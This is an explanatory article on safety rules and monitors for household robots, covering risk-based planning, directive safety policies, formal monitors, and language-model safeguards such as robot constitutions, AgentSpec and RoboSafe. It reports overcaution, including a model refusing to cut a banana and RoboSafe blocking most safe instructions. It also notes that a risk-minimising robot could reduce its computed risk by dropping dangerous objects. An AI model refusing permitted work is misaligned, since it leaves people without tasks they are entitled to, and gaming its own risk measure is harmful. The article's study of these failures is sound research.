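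This protects the robot against a broken device or a compiler error, but not against a mistake in the rules or the attributes, because all the copies use the same ones. If nobody labelled a jug "plastic", every copy returns zero and the voter detects no disagreement. If two teams labelled the objects independently, the voter would detect many of these mistakes, but the labelling work would double.

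Ertle's experiments don't test the voter. In his test of the server, a robot carries a bowl of coffee along a fixed path past a power plug, a cooking plate and a hairdryer while a person crosses the scene. The server received ten successive situations and returned the separate risk values and their sum for each. The robot didn't use these results, so the test only shows that the calculation works, and Ertle notes that the values in the rules aren't realistic.

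### Planning with risk as a cost

To plan, the robot predicts the situation that each possible action would produce, then the situations that could follow from those, and so on. The result is a network of situations connected by actions. The server assigns a risk value to every situation. The planner then searches for the path to the goal with the lowest total risk, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding routes through networks.

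The planner can identify the danger of putting a bowl on the hob from the bowl's final position, without knowing the exact movement of the arm. But a bowl might also pass over a hot plate on its way to a safe place. In Ertle's design, the planner therefore sets limits for the movement control, such as a minimum distance, and the robot keeps checking for risks while it moves.

Ertle and colleagues tested the planner in an arcade game in which a character has to cross a grid to reach an exit, avoiding three squares of acid and a monster that moves from side to side. The only safety principle sets the risk to 1, or 100 per cent, when the character is on the same square as acid or the monster. Each step carries a penalty of 1 plus the risk, in per cent, of the situation it leads to.

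With these costs alone, the character would walk right along the edge of the acid, where a single mistake kills it. Ertle and colleagues therefore add a safety margin, which they calculate as if the character chose its next *n* actions at random. If one of three possible moves is fatal, the situation gets a risk of 33 per cent. If one of three moves in the situation before leads there, that earlier situation gets 0.33 × 0.33, or about 11 per cent, for a margin of two actions. For the whole network, the calculation is

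RPₙ = Mⁿ × Rᵀ,

where M contains the probabilities of getting from one situation to another with one random action, and R contains the risk values from the safety principles.

In a simplified version without the monster, the network had 23 situations. The planner chose a nine-step path instead of the shortest one, which has five steps and runs beside the acid. With the monster and an emerald that the character could collect, the network grew to 816 situations. For a margin of two actions, the plan that included the emerald took 42 steps, with a highest risk of 37.5 per cent and a penalty of 111 points. The character waited for the monster to move out of the way before passing it. A plan without the emerald had a penalty of 22 points and no risk, so the emerald would have to be worth at least 89 points to justify collecting it.

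This cost formula gives one percentage point of risk the same weight as one step, although Ertle calls it very safety-oriented. The planner will therefore choose a path with a 1 per cent risk of death over a risk-free path that is two steps longer. This does no harm in the game, because the risks near the acid only apply to a character that moves at random, but it would be unacceptable in a kitchen where the risk values stood for real accidents. Network size is another obstacle, since adding two elements to a small game multiplied the number of situations by 35. Ertle expects that larger problems may require planning only part of the way at a time.

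### The robot experiment

For his experiment with a real robot, Ertle used a small wheeled platform on a grid of 15 by 10 fields. Boxes with pictures on them represented objects such as a cooking plate, a power plug and a person. Each box had a printed pattern on top that let an overhead camera identify and locate it. The robot had no gripper, so the experimenter put an object on the platform and the robot treated it as gripped. About once a second, a computer read the scene, predicted the possible situations, assessed their risks and made a new plan.

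Each step cost 0.1, the risk values were added to the cost, and reaching the goal earned 2 points. The robot was not allowed to enter any situation with a total risk of 0.1 or more. This limit and the six safety principles determine how much distance the robot has to keep. The last column below follows from Ertle's parameters, although he doesn't list these distances himself:

| Object on the robot | Object nearby | Severity | Fields the robot can't enter |
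|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee bowl | Person | 0.1 | Up to 1 field away |
| Coffee bowl | Cooking plate | 0.15 | Up to 2 |
| Coffee bowl | Power plug | 0.6 | Up to 5 |
| Cleaning solvent | Cooking plate | 0.7 | Up to 6 |
| Gun | Person | 1 | Up to 45, which is more than the whole grid |

The robot drove straight to the goal when nothing was in the way and made a detour around a person. When carrying the coffee bowl, it found no acceptable path past a person and a power plug, so it stayed where it was. After the experimenter moved the objects, it found an acceptable path. When carrying the cleaning solvent, it could pass close to a person. The database lists the solvent as "toxic", but none of the six rules refers to that attribute, so this may well have been a missed alarm.

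In the last scene, the experimenter put the gun on the robot with a person present. Every field on the grid was then too dangerous. The robot's fallback allowed it to take the action with the lowest risk, so it drove to the corner farthest from the person. Ertle warns that a robot with this fallback can get stuck, because it considers only the next step.

The robot could only drive, so it could not put the gun down. If it could have, the fallback would have made it drop the gun on the floor beside the person. The rule about the gun applies only while the robot is carrying it, so, read literally, it assigns no risk to a gun on the floor. For the same reason, a robot holding a plastic bowl over a hot plate could reduce the computed risk by letting go. To prevent this, engineers would have to keep applying the rules to objects after the robot has put them down.

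The experiment shows that the parts work together on a physical robot. It provides no evidence about how many accidents the rules would prevent, since Ertle describes individual scenes and doesn't report the number of trials or failures. The printed patterns also meant that the robot didn't have to recognise objects, and it didn't predict where people would go.

### Commands instead of risk values

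A directive rule commands an action, for example "if the distance is below the limit, back off". Wardziński (2008), in *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles*, proposed dynamic risk assessment as the alternative. According to Ertle, Wardziński objected that the interaction of commands in a complex system may become unmanageable or even erroneous. Suppose a robot carrying hot coffee is in a narrow passage between a person and a power plug. One rule commands it to move away from the person, and another commands it to move away from the plug. Engineers have to decide beforehand which command takes priority in every combination that might occur. If both rules return risk values instead, the planner can compare the available positions.

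In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue that if engineers have to fix all safety measures in advance, they must make very strict worst-case assumptions, which make it impossible to develop an autonomous system at a reasonable cost.

The case for commands is that they are easier to check and faster to carry out. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) describes a control system built on this basis. Its "safety policies" are if-then rules that sit between the robot's control programs and its motors. A policy can let a motor run, slow it or stop it, and the control programs can't override that decision. But they can detect which policy intervened and switch to another behaviour, such as driving round an obstacle. The system treats forward and backward movement as separate functions, so a policy can stop the robot from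 approaching a danger and still let it retreat.

Woodman and colleagues wrote 22 policies for a robot that sorts parts and sometimes takes one from a person. Three abort the task (for instance, if there is a fire), 14 stop some or all of the motors, and five slow the robot down. In a simulation, they injected a faulty command to drive forward while the robot stood at a table, and the policy for tables blocked it. They note that this result was to be expected, but it means engineers can change a control program, or even make mistakes in it, without disabling the protection.

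The system was also fairly fast, restricting the motors an average of 218 milliseconds after a person stepped in front of the robot, over 20 trials. At its speed of 0.15 metres per second, the robot would travel about 3 centimetres in that time. Ertle's robot made a new plan about once a second, and would travel 15 centimetres between plans at the same speed. The comparison is rough because his cycle included planning a whole path.

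Even short commands can contain mistakes. One policy printed in Woodman and colleagues' paper stops the robot if an obstacle is closer than 200 millimetres *and* confidence in the reading is at least 0.7. If the sensor fails, confidence falls below 0.7, the condition becomes false, and the robot may drive on. But their description of the policy says the robot stops if either the distance *or* the confidence is too low, and in their tests a sensor fault did stop the robot, so the error is probably only in the printed version. One careful reading was enough to find it, which supports the claim that commands are easy to check one at a time.

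Safety policies are harder to check together than individually. When two policies restrict the same motor, the more severe restriction applies. When they contradict each other, the robot stops, which may not always be safe. Woodman and colleagues are developing a tool to find contradictions in advance, but it compares only two policies at a time. With 22 policies, it can check the 231 pairs but not the 1,540 groups of three. Wardziński had this difficulty of checking policies together in mind.

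### Checking that the robot can still work

SMOF, a framework from the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, uses computer search to deal with the interaction of commands. Engineers use it to develop the rules for a monitor, an independent device that watches the robot and intervenes. *Case Study Report*, an account of an industrial application, describes how the engineers turn each hazard into an invariant, a condition that must always hold, and combine the invariants with the monitor's available interventions. In *SMOF*, Machin, Guiochet and colleagues base the rules on a safety margin, so that the monitor intervenes before the robot violates an invariant.

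Suppose the invariant is that plastic in the gripper stays at least 15 centimetres from the hob, with a margin from 15 to 20 centimetres. One possible rule is to lock the arm as soon as a plastic bowl it is holding enters the margin. A model checker, a program that goes through all the states a model can reach, would confirm that the bowl never gets closer than 15 centimetres. But the arm would then stay locked permanently, even with the bowl still 19 centimetres away. SMOF therefore also checks permissiveness, meaning that the robot can still do its work. The locking rule would fail this check, while a rule that blocks only movements towards the hob would pass both checks.

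Often the search finds no rule that is both safe and permissive enough. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* explains that this usually happens because the general standard of permissiveness is very demanding. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* proposes specifying the tasks the robot actually has to perform, which allows more solutions. A kitchen robot has to reach the sink and the table, but it doesn't need to hold plastic 17 centimetres from a hob. Later extensions help engineers diagnose why a safe rule is too restrictive and suggest new interventions. The laboratory has applied SMOF to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

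The proof is about a model, so it holds for the real robot only if the robot measures distances correctly and stops within the margin. The permissiveness check covers what remains possible. It does not measure how often the monitor intervenes, so a rule could pass and still raise many false alarms.

Commands seem best for dangers that leave little time and always require the same response, such as a person in front of a moving robot. Risk values are more useful for choosing where to put a bowl, because many places are acceptable and some are better than others. Ertle's robot used both, since its ban on situations with a risk of 0.1 or more is a command.

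### When the robot isn't sure what it is holding

In another of Ertle's simulated scenes, the robot brings a watering can close to the stove, and the recogniser is uncertain what the object is. The table uses his confidences and severities and assumes that the can is so close that the accident probability is 1. For each possible object, it includes only the worst rule:

| What the object may be | Confidence | Risk if it is | Risk × confidence |
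|---|---|---|---|
| Metal watering can | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Plastic watering can | 7% | 0.15 | 0.0105 |
| Petrol can | 2% | 0.7 | 0.0140 |
| Unknown object | 1% | 1 | 0.0100 |

A robot computes a risk of zero if it relies on the most likely match. If it multiplies each risk by the confidence in that match and adds the results, it gets 0.0345, below the limit of 0.1 in the robot experiment. If it treats every plausible match as present, it gets at least 0.7 and keeps away from the stove.

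Multiplying gives the average harm to be expected, provided that the confidences are accurate. Of the objects that the recogniser rates as 2 per cent likely to be a petrol can, about 2 in 100 should be one. If the true share were 10 in 100, the petrol can alone would contribute 0.07. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to monitor machine-learning recognisers, which could help to detect such errors. The product also does not show how uncertain the robot is. A value of 0.014 could mean a small chance of petrol near a flame or a certain but trivial accident. In the first case, the robot should look at the object again from another side, so it needs to keep the confidence as a separate number.

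Treating every plausible match as present is more cautious, but the robot would soon be unable to work, because few recognisers are completely certain. Engineers need a confidence cut-off below which the robot ignores a match, and it should be lower for worse accidents. Woodman and colleagues calculate the cut-off by multiplying a weight for the risk by a weight for the severity. A policy that permits a movement requires a confidence of at least this product, and a policy that restricts a movement requires at least 1 minus the product. For a robot that carries an object near a person, the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, so the product is 0.75. The robot therefore slows down even if it is only 25 per cent confident that a person is there.

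The principle is sound, but their confidence isn't a probability. It depends on how much repeated readings differ:

confidence = 2r − σ/n,

where *r* is the confidence that the policy requires, σ is the standard deviation of the readings and *n* is their number. If *r* is 0.7 and all the readings are identical, the result is 1.4. A sensor that makes the same mistake every time therefore gets the highest possible confidence.

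Ertle's entry for unknown objects partly solves the problem of objects that nobody listed. If the confidences for an object add up to less than 100 per cent, the remainder counts as confidence that the object is unknown and lethal. The rule covers only the object in the gripper, so although the stove's confidences add up to 99 per cent, the missing 1 per cent has no effect. The rule also fails if the recogniser confidently mistakes a new object for a familiar one.

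### Combining several risks

A situation often contains several hazards, and the planner needs a single number. Suppose that in Ertle's server test, the robot with the coffee bowl is one field away from both the power plug and the cooking plate. His rules then give 0.6 for an electric shock, 0.4 for melting plastic and 0.05 for a collision with each object. There are three common ways to combine them:

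- The **maximum** is 0.60.
- The **sum** is 1.10.
- The **joint probability** that at least one accident happens is 1 − (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.78, if the values are probabilities and the accidents are independent.

Taking the maximum risk does not account for hazards adding up. Five hazards with a risk of 0.09 each have a maximum of 0.09, so the robot could enter the situation under a limit of 0.1, although the risks sum to 0.45. Woodman and colleagues use the maximum when they weigh risks to people, movable objects and fixed objects.

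Ertle uses the sum. If each value is a probability times a severity, the sum is the expected total harm, even if the accidents depend on each other. Summing matters in the robot experiment when the coffee bowl is two fields from the cooking plate. The risk from heat is 0.0999, just within the limit, and a collision risk of 0.01 takes the total over it. But the sum can exceed 1, the value meant for the worst possible accident, and it can count one accident twice. For a petrol can beside the stove, the rule about flammable liquids gives 0.7 and the rule about plastic adds 0.15, although both may concern the same fire. Writing more detailed rules can therefore raise the computed risk even when the danger stays the same.

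The joint probability can't exceed 1, but it relies on an unstated assumption that the hazards are independent. They may not be, since a robot that stumbles may spill coffee over both the person and the plug. The joint probability is also misleading when severities differ, because it counts a scald and a death equally.

For small risks, the sum and the joint probability are almost the same: ten risks of 0.001 have a sum of 0.0100 and a joint probability of 0.00996. Engineers can therefore use the sum for planning, avoid overlapping rules, and set a separate limit for each hazard. But a single number can't distinguish a scald that is certain to happen, with a severity of 0.1, from a one-in-ten chance of death. Ertle's kitchen simulation shows this difference with a risk curve, which gives the probability of an accident of at least a given severity. Engineers can read such a curve, but a path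 planner that minimises a single number can't use it directly.

### The hairdryer beside the basin

In the hairdryer scenario, the owner wants the robot to move the plugged-in hairdryer away from the full basin. A rule against handling mains devices near water prevents the robot from dropping the hairdryer in, but also from removing the danger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each time a person uses the basin there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they knock the hairdryer in and are killed, and that people will use the basin ten times before somebody else clears the hairdryer away. If the robot tries to move the hairdryer, it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dropping it into the water, which would kill anybody with their hands in the basin. If the bathroom is empty when the hairdryer falls in, there is a 1 in 50 chance that somebody will touch the water before the power is off.

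| Action | Risk of death with a person at the basin | Risk of death in an empty bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the hairdryer | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| Take it away now | 0.00050 | 0.00001 |
| Wait until the person has gone, then take it | 0.00011 | – |

In an empty bathroom, the robot should take the hairdryer at once, because leaving it is 100 times as dangerous as taking it. If somebody is at the basin, it should wait. Banning the robot from handling the hairdryer leads to the most dangerous result in both cases. This isn't a decisive argument against commands, because engineers who had compared the risks beforehand could write "don't pick up a mains device beside water while somebody is using the water", and the robot would do the same as one that compares risks itself. Ertle's own wording, that the robot should not bring electrical devices too close to water, would allow it to take the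 hairdryer away.

A robot with risk values doesn't automatically make the right comparison either. Ertle's rules about pairs of objects apply only when the robot is carrying one of the two, so leaving the hairdryer beside the basin has a risk of zero and the robot never touches it. Engineers would also need rules for pairs of objects that the robot isn't holding, up to 1,770 more pairs in the hypothetical home with 60 objects in the surroundings.

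The decision also depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Suppose the engineers add the missing rule, and the risk value is 0.3 while the hairdryer lies beside the basin, 0.6 while the robot holds it there and 0 once it is a metre away. A robot that considers only the next step leaves the hairdryer alone, because 0.3 is less than 0.6. A planner that adds up the risk over six time steps gets 1.8 for leaving it and 0.6 for taking it away, so it takes the hairdryer away. But a strict limit of 0.1 would still stop the robot from picking it up, so the limit needs an exception for actions that end a greater danger.

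Sometimes the estimated risks of two actions are too close to decide between them. If the person stays at the basin, taking the hairdryer away is only half as dangerous as leaving it, and it would become the more dangerous choice if the gripper dropped wet objects three times as often. The robot would do better to ask the person to step back and pull out the plug, but the planner can choose this only if the engineers have included it among the robot's actions.

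## Letting a language model write or apply the rules

The rules so far work only for objects that somebody has labelled. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, contains much knowledge that no robot engineer had to enter, such as that salad bowls are often plastic, that cutting boards burn, and that a silicone baking mould belongs in the oven. A vision-language model also accepts pictures, so it can connect this knowledge with what the robot's camera shows.

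Roboticists have used language models for safety in three ways. A model can check each proposed action against principles written in plain language. It can infer which combinations of objects are dangerous and pass them to the motion controller as regions that the arm must not enter. Or it can write if-then rules that ordinary program code enforces.

### Judging actions against a constitution

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put before every request to the model. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes how the robot system AutoRT used one to filter out unsafe tasks. AutoRT's developers wrote its constitution by hand, but Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind generated constitutions automatically in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

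The method started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then generated several contexts for the new picture, with harmless and harmful instructions for each, and wrote rules against the harmful ones. A picture with an added chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The contexts matter because picking up the chainsaw may be reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.

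This produces far too many rules, so a merging program added each one to the constitution only if it was new and caused no ethical conflict. Sermanet and colleagues also used 338,265 reports from American emergency departments, mainly to generate test questions. Their method can derive rules from injury reports too, but the rules in the robot constitutions they tested came from the pictures.

To check an action, the model receives the constitution, the picture, the context and the instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini reported a violation, cited a rule about hazards from fire and electricity, and suggested turning off the stove first.

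For the salad bowl, the instruction would be to put it on the free surface near the sink. Nobody needs to have labelled the bowl or the hob, but the instruction itself is harmless, so the model has to recognise the danger from the picture. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that many of their generated instructions can be judged without the picture. They collected another 159 instructions by hand for which the picture is essential, but these are a small part of their ASIMOV benchmark, so a good overall score doesn't show that a model would detect the danger from the hob. If the hob is cold, the answer depends on how the model interprets a general rule about potential hazards.

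The benchmark measures how often the model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable, whether because it is dangerous or because it has another fault, such as rudeness. Without a constitution, Gemini agreed in 83.6 per cent of cases. With a constitution of 128 rules, it agreed in up to 87.7 per cent, but that constitution has almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. With a two-line constitution about what a good person would do, it agreed in 88.8 per cent. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, so the highest score will somewhat overstate how well the best one works.

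They report only this combined accuracy, not the share of hazards caught or of harmless instructions blocked. If half of the instructions were undesirable, a model that is wrong in 12.3 per cent of cases could miss about a quarter of the harmful instructions and block no harmless ones, or catch every harmful instruction and block about a quarter of the harmless ones.

### Amending a rule that is too broad

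In a live demonstration, the model clearly over-generalised a rule in its constitution that protected fragile items, and refused to let somebody cut a banana. It also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing, but Sermanet and colleagues regard this as a moral judgement on which people differ.

A language model can amend overly general rules automatically. It generates a situation in which following a rule would have a bad result, amends the rule to handle that situation, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations or reaches a set number of rounds. For Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, the situation is a patient who needs life-saving surgery, and the amendment replaces the absolute ban with the aim of minimising harm. The same procedure, applied to "keep plastic away from stoves", might generate the case of a silicone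 mould and exempt objects made for cooking.

The amendments did not always help. The table shows agreement with people's judgements in normal use, as a percentage:

| Constitution | Before | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 rules from pictures | 79.1 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 22 times |
| 128 rules from pictures | 85.6 | 80.6 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 24 times |
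| Asimov's three laws | 85.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 81.5 | 3 times |

The best-known result, an improvement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent for the 32 rules, is an average of this score and a second one, for which the prompt told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution. About two thirds of the improvement came from the second score. The reversed test also shows how much of the judgement comes from the written text. With 64 unamended rules, reversing the prompt lowered accuracy from 84.0 to 65.1 per cent, where guessing gives about 50. The model therefore supplies most of the meaning, and an inspector who reads "I should always prioritize the safety and well-being of humans" learns little about what the robot will do with a bowl.

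### The later ASIMOV benchmarks

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into smaller parts. Its ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark has 319 written scenarios based on injury reports, 287 generated videos that change from safe to unsafe, and 164 pictures with a physical limit the model must respect.

The best models of September 2025 were good at naming dangers in text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right type of injury from four options in 92.3 per cent of cases on average. They were worse at judging whether an action would eliminate, reduce or increase the risk, or leave it unchanged, and the highest score was 74 per cent. A robot needs this second ability more, because it has to choose what to do. Recognising risks was also harder in videos than in text, with a gap of 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per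 cent for GPT-5.

In the picture test, the model gets a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and has to point to the objects it may lift. Every picture contains a forbidden object, and models pointed to one in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. The test doesn't count the opposite error, failing to point to a permitted object, so a model that never pointed at anything would get a perfect score. Newer models may do much better on all these tests.

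The successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model that directs a robot by calling other programs. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it checks whether the model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's new model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Neither announcement reports how often the model refused harmless calls.

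### Turning dangerous combinations into limits on movement

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model before the arm moves and leave it out of the control loop. Their system works in four steps:

1. It builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 pictures with depth information, and gives each object a name from a fixed list of categories.
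2. It asks the model GPT-4o about the held object and each object in the scene, for instance whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above the laptop. There are 12 spatial relations, including "above", "under" and "around". The system repeats each query and takes the majority answer.
3. It turns each unsafe relation into a region. For "above the laptop", it extends the laptop's outline upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around it.
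4. While the arm moves, a filter checks every command 45 times a second and changes it as little as possible to keep the gripper out of these regions.

The filter uses a number *h* that is zero at the edge of a forbidden region and grows with distance from it. It allows only movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

so *h* may fall only slowly when it is already small. Normally α(h) = h². If the model recommends caution near an object, the system can use h²/4 instead. At h = 0.4, the permitted rate of approach then drops from 0.16 to 0.04. The gripper can get closer and closer to the region but never enters it, provided that it starts outside and the map is right.

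For the salad bowl, GPT-4o would presumably mark "above the stove" as unsafe, and the robot could neither put the bowl down there nor carry it across. Unlike Ertle's distance rule, this restriction depends on direction. But the region has no upper limit, so the robot couldn't put a plastic box on a shelf over the stove either. The map stores names and shapes but not temperatures, so the system treats the stove as hot, as Ertle's rule does, unless the scene description includes the fact that it is off.

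Brunke and colleagues tested the model's answers against a set of just over 50 known constraints. With one query per combination, GPT-4o found 99 per cent of them, and 60 per cent of the constraints it produced were correct. At that rate, it would add about 33 needless constraints for every 50 real ones. When a single query covered the whole scene, it found only 78 per cent of the known constraints, and only 29 per cent of those it produced were correct. The researchers adjusted the wording of the queries until the results on this set were good enough, so the figures for a new kitchen may be worse. They did not measure the share of harmless tasks blocked, which depends on where the needless constraints apply as well as how many there are. A forbidden region over the only free worktop would block far more tasks than one in an unused corner.

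On the real arm, people steered various objects through three scenes, with 40 trajectories for each version of the filter. A cup of water was in a forbidden region up to 65 per cent of the time with a filter that prevented only collisions, and never with the full filter. The model had produced the limits, so this result shows that the controller obeys them but not that they are right. In a kitchen, the filter also kept a pressurised spray can off a stove and a metal cup out of a microwave. In a bottle-carrying task, people completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, so the limits don't seem to have slowed them down.

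### Writing rules for ordinary code to enforce

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, is a small programming language for safety rules. Each rule has a trigger, which is an event such as picking something up, a check, which is a list of conditions, and an enforcement, which is what happens if the conditions are true. The program can stop the action, ask the user, run another action or have the language model reconsider. A rule for the stove might look like this, with made-up names for the conditions:

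```
rule @plastic_on_stove
trigger put
check
    holding_plastic
    target_is_heat_source
enforce
    stop
end
```

This is Ertle's condition with a command in place of the risk function. The robot still needs to find out whether the bowl is plastic, so the missing label remains a problem unless a vision-language model supplies it. But once the rule exists, the check takes milliseconds and always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

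Wang and colleagues tested rules for household robots on SafeAgentBench, a collection of simulated tasks, and report that AgentSpec prevented all hazardous actions in ten categories. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules from a few examples, the rules caught 70.96 per cent of the hazards, and 95.56 per cent of their alarms were correct.

The second figure is the share of alarms that were correct, not the share of harmless tasks that the rules let through. SafeAgentBench contains 450 hazardous tasks and 300 harmless ones. If the test had the same mix, o1's rules would have blocked about 15 of the 300 harmless tasks, or 5 per cent. In a home where only one task in twenty is hazardous, 43 per cent of the same rules' alarms would be correct. The rules would still be far better than the crude rule about plastic and heat, but they would miss nearly three hazards in ten.

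In *RoboSafe* (2025), a vision-language model writes new rules while the robot works. Before each action, the model lists the visible objects with their states and materials. It looks up similar cases in a memory, reasons about the danger in words, and then writes conditions as program code. If any condition is true, the program blocks the action. For example, turning on a microwave is harmless with food inside but dangerous with a metal fork, and the model can write a condition for the fork when it sees one.

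A second set of rules sets time limits. At the start of a task, the model derives requirements from the instruction, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot misses the limit, the program inserts the missing action into the plan. This covers a forgotten stove only if the robot turned it on itself, and because the limit is a number of steps, it can last seconds or many minutes.

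With the salad bowl, the model could detect that the bowl is plastic and the hotplate is glowing, and write a condition that blocks the placement. If the hotplate were cold, it might write no condition. *RoboSafe* reports 36.8 per cent less risk than the best competing safeguards, with nearly unchanged performance on ordinary tasks, in trials that included a physical robot arm. But in an independent test, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), RoboSafe intercepted 91 per cent of safe instructions, and only 11.33 per cent of safe tasks were completed.

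The two results come from different tests, and the memory may be one reason they differ. Its first examples come from SafeAgentBench, so the model may write sensible conditions for tasks that resemble them and excessive ones elsewhere. The program also saves any new condition that runs without an error, even one that wrongly bans all bowls from all surfaces.

### Knowing about a hazard and acting on it

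A model that can name a danger when asked may still ignore it when planning. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that robot planners in SafeAgentBench refused only 5 to 10 per cent of hazardous instructions and carried out up to 69 per cent of the detailed ones. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) found that a better language model improved the plans but hardly improved safety. These planners are older than the models that named 92.3 per cent of injury types a year later, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, much of the gap probably arises because models in the injury test were asked which danger was present, whereas a planner has to check for danger without being asked.

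SafeAgentBench mostly puts the danger in the instruction. In *IS-Bench* (2025), the instruction is an ordinary household task and the danger appears while the robot carries it out, as with the bowl. Its 161 simulated scenarios contain 388 risks, and the test checks whether the robot takes each precaution at the right point. The models' main difficulty was noticing the risks. Prompting them to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. The hazard matrix has an advantage in finding risks, because engineers using it must consider every pair, whether or not it looks suspicious.

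A choice between obeying and refusing is also too narrow for a kitchen. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, give the model six possible responses across 1,632 tests. With a plastic bowl and a stove, the robot could:

- carry out the order directly, if the surface is not a stove after all;
- refuse;
- ask whether the stove is off;
- put the bowl down in a safer place;
- remove a bowl that is already on the plate;
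- call a person, if the bowl is burning.

A test that counts only refusals would treat the fourth response as a failure or miss it, although it is usually the best one.

Most of these tests take place in simulation, which may hide some false alarms. *LEASH* (2026) describes robots controlled by large models that worked smoothly in simulated scenes but struggled in similar real ones with people present, as they usually are in a home.

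### What a model adds to hand-written attributes

The clearest gain is that a language model can cover more objects and hazards. It can identify that a wooden cutting board and an unlisted toy will both burn, and it may also identify which cleaning agents must not be mixed. Coverage is still limited in the system of Brunke and colleagues, which gives every object the closest name on a fixed list, even if none fits.

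A model can also account for exceptions that would each require a new attribute, such as a silicone mould in the oven, a pan whose handle points away from the flame, or an unplugged stove. It isn't restricted to pairs, so it could recognise the danger of pushing a chair under an open window when a toddler is nearby. None of the tests above measures how reliably models recognise such combinations of three.

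Engineers could get much of this benefit without giving the model any control. The model could fill in the attributes for each new object, and a person could check them before the robot uses them. The rules would stay fixed. The model's mistakes would then look like ordinary labelling mistakes, which an engineer could find and correct in the database.

### Repeatability, inspection and response time

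The three uses differ in how much they give up in return, mainly because the model does its work at different times:

| Use | When the model answers | What an engineer can read beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by a constitution | Before every action | The principles, but not how the model will apply them |
| Motion limits | Once for each scene and held object | The limits, if the scene is known |
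| AgentSpec rules | Before the robot goes into service | Every rule |
| RoboSafe | At the start of a task and before every action | The stored examples, but not the next rule |

A language model can give different answers to the same question, which is why Brunke and colleagues take a majority vote. If each answer were right 90 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of three answers would be right 97.2 per cent of the time. But a model that mistakes a ceramic hob for a worktop will probably give the same wrong answer all three times. Replacing the model with a newer version may also change the robot's behaviour, even if the constitution stays the same. A new model does not change how rules in AgentSpec's form are applied unless somebody uses it to rewrite them.

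Robots also need small, fast models, but Jindal and colleagues found that these generally did worse. GPT-5-mini was 20 per cent less accurate than GPT-5 at naming injuries. More reasoning time improved the results for models of every size, but a robot approaching a child may not have that time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment to prevent an injury were off by an average of 0.75 seconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers about 37 centimetres in that time, and it travels further while the model produces its answer.

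Even that figure comes from recorded videos, which can be paused while the model computes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists RT-Safe as a benchmark in which the world keeps moving during that time, though only in simulation. A delay of a few seconds does little harm in the case of the bowl, because the robot can hold it over the worktop until the answer arrives.

### Replacing the fixed rules or keeping them as a floor

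The argument for replacing fixed rules is that their false alarms remain if they keep a veto. In the earlier example of 1,000 placements beside the stove, the simple rule raised 857 false alarms. Adding a model that can also block actions removes none of them and adds its own. The model's knowledge about cold plates and silicone couldn't prevent the rule's false alarms, because the rule would overrule it. Fixed rules also can't keep up with new objects, and a manufacturer might keep adding exceptions until nobody understands the whole list.

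The argument for keeping fixed rules is that nobody can yet say how often a model will miss a hazard in a particular home. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop when people enter the work area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Sermanet and colleagues likewise do not intend their constitutions for uses that require safety guarantees. A fixed rule keeps working when the network connection fails, and an engineer can test its logic completely for the inputs it uses.

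At present the case for keeping some fixed rules seems stronger, but they should differ from Ertle's. A rule with an absolute veto should be narrow and almost always right, such as "never release plastic onto a plate that the sensor reads as above 100 °C". Limits on speed and force near people should also be rules of this kind. The hazards such a rule misses matter less when a model is checking for the rest.

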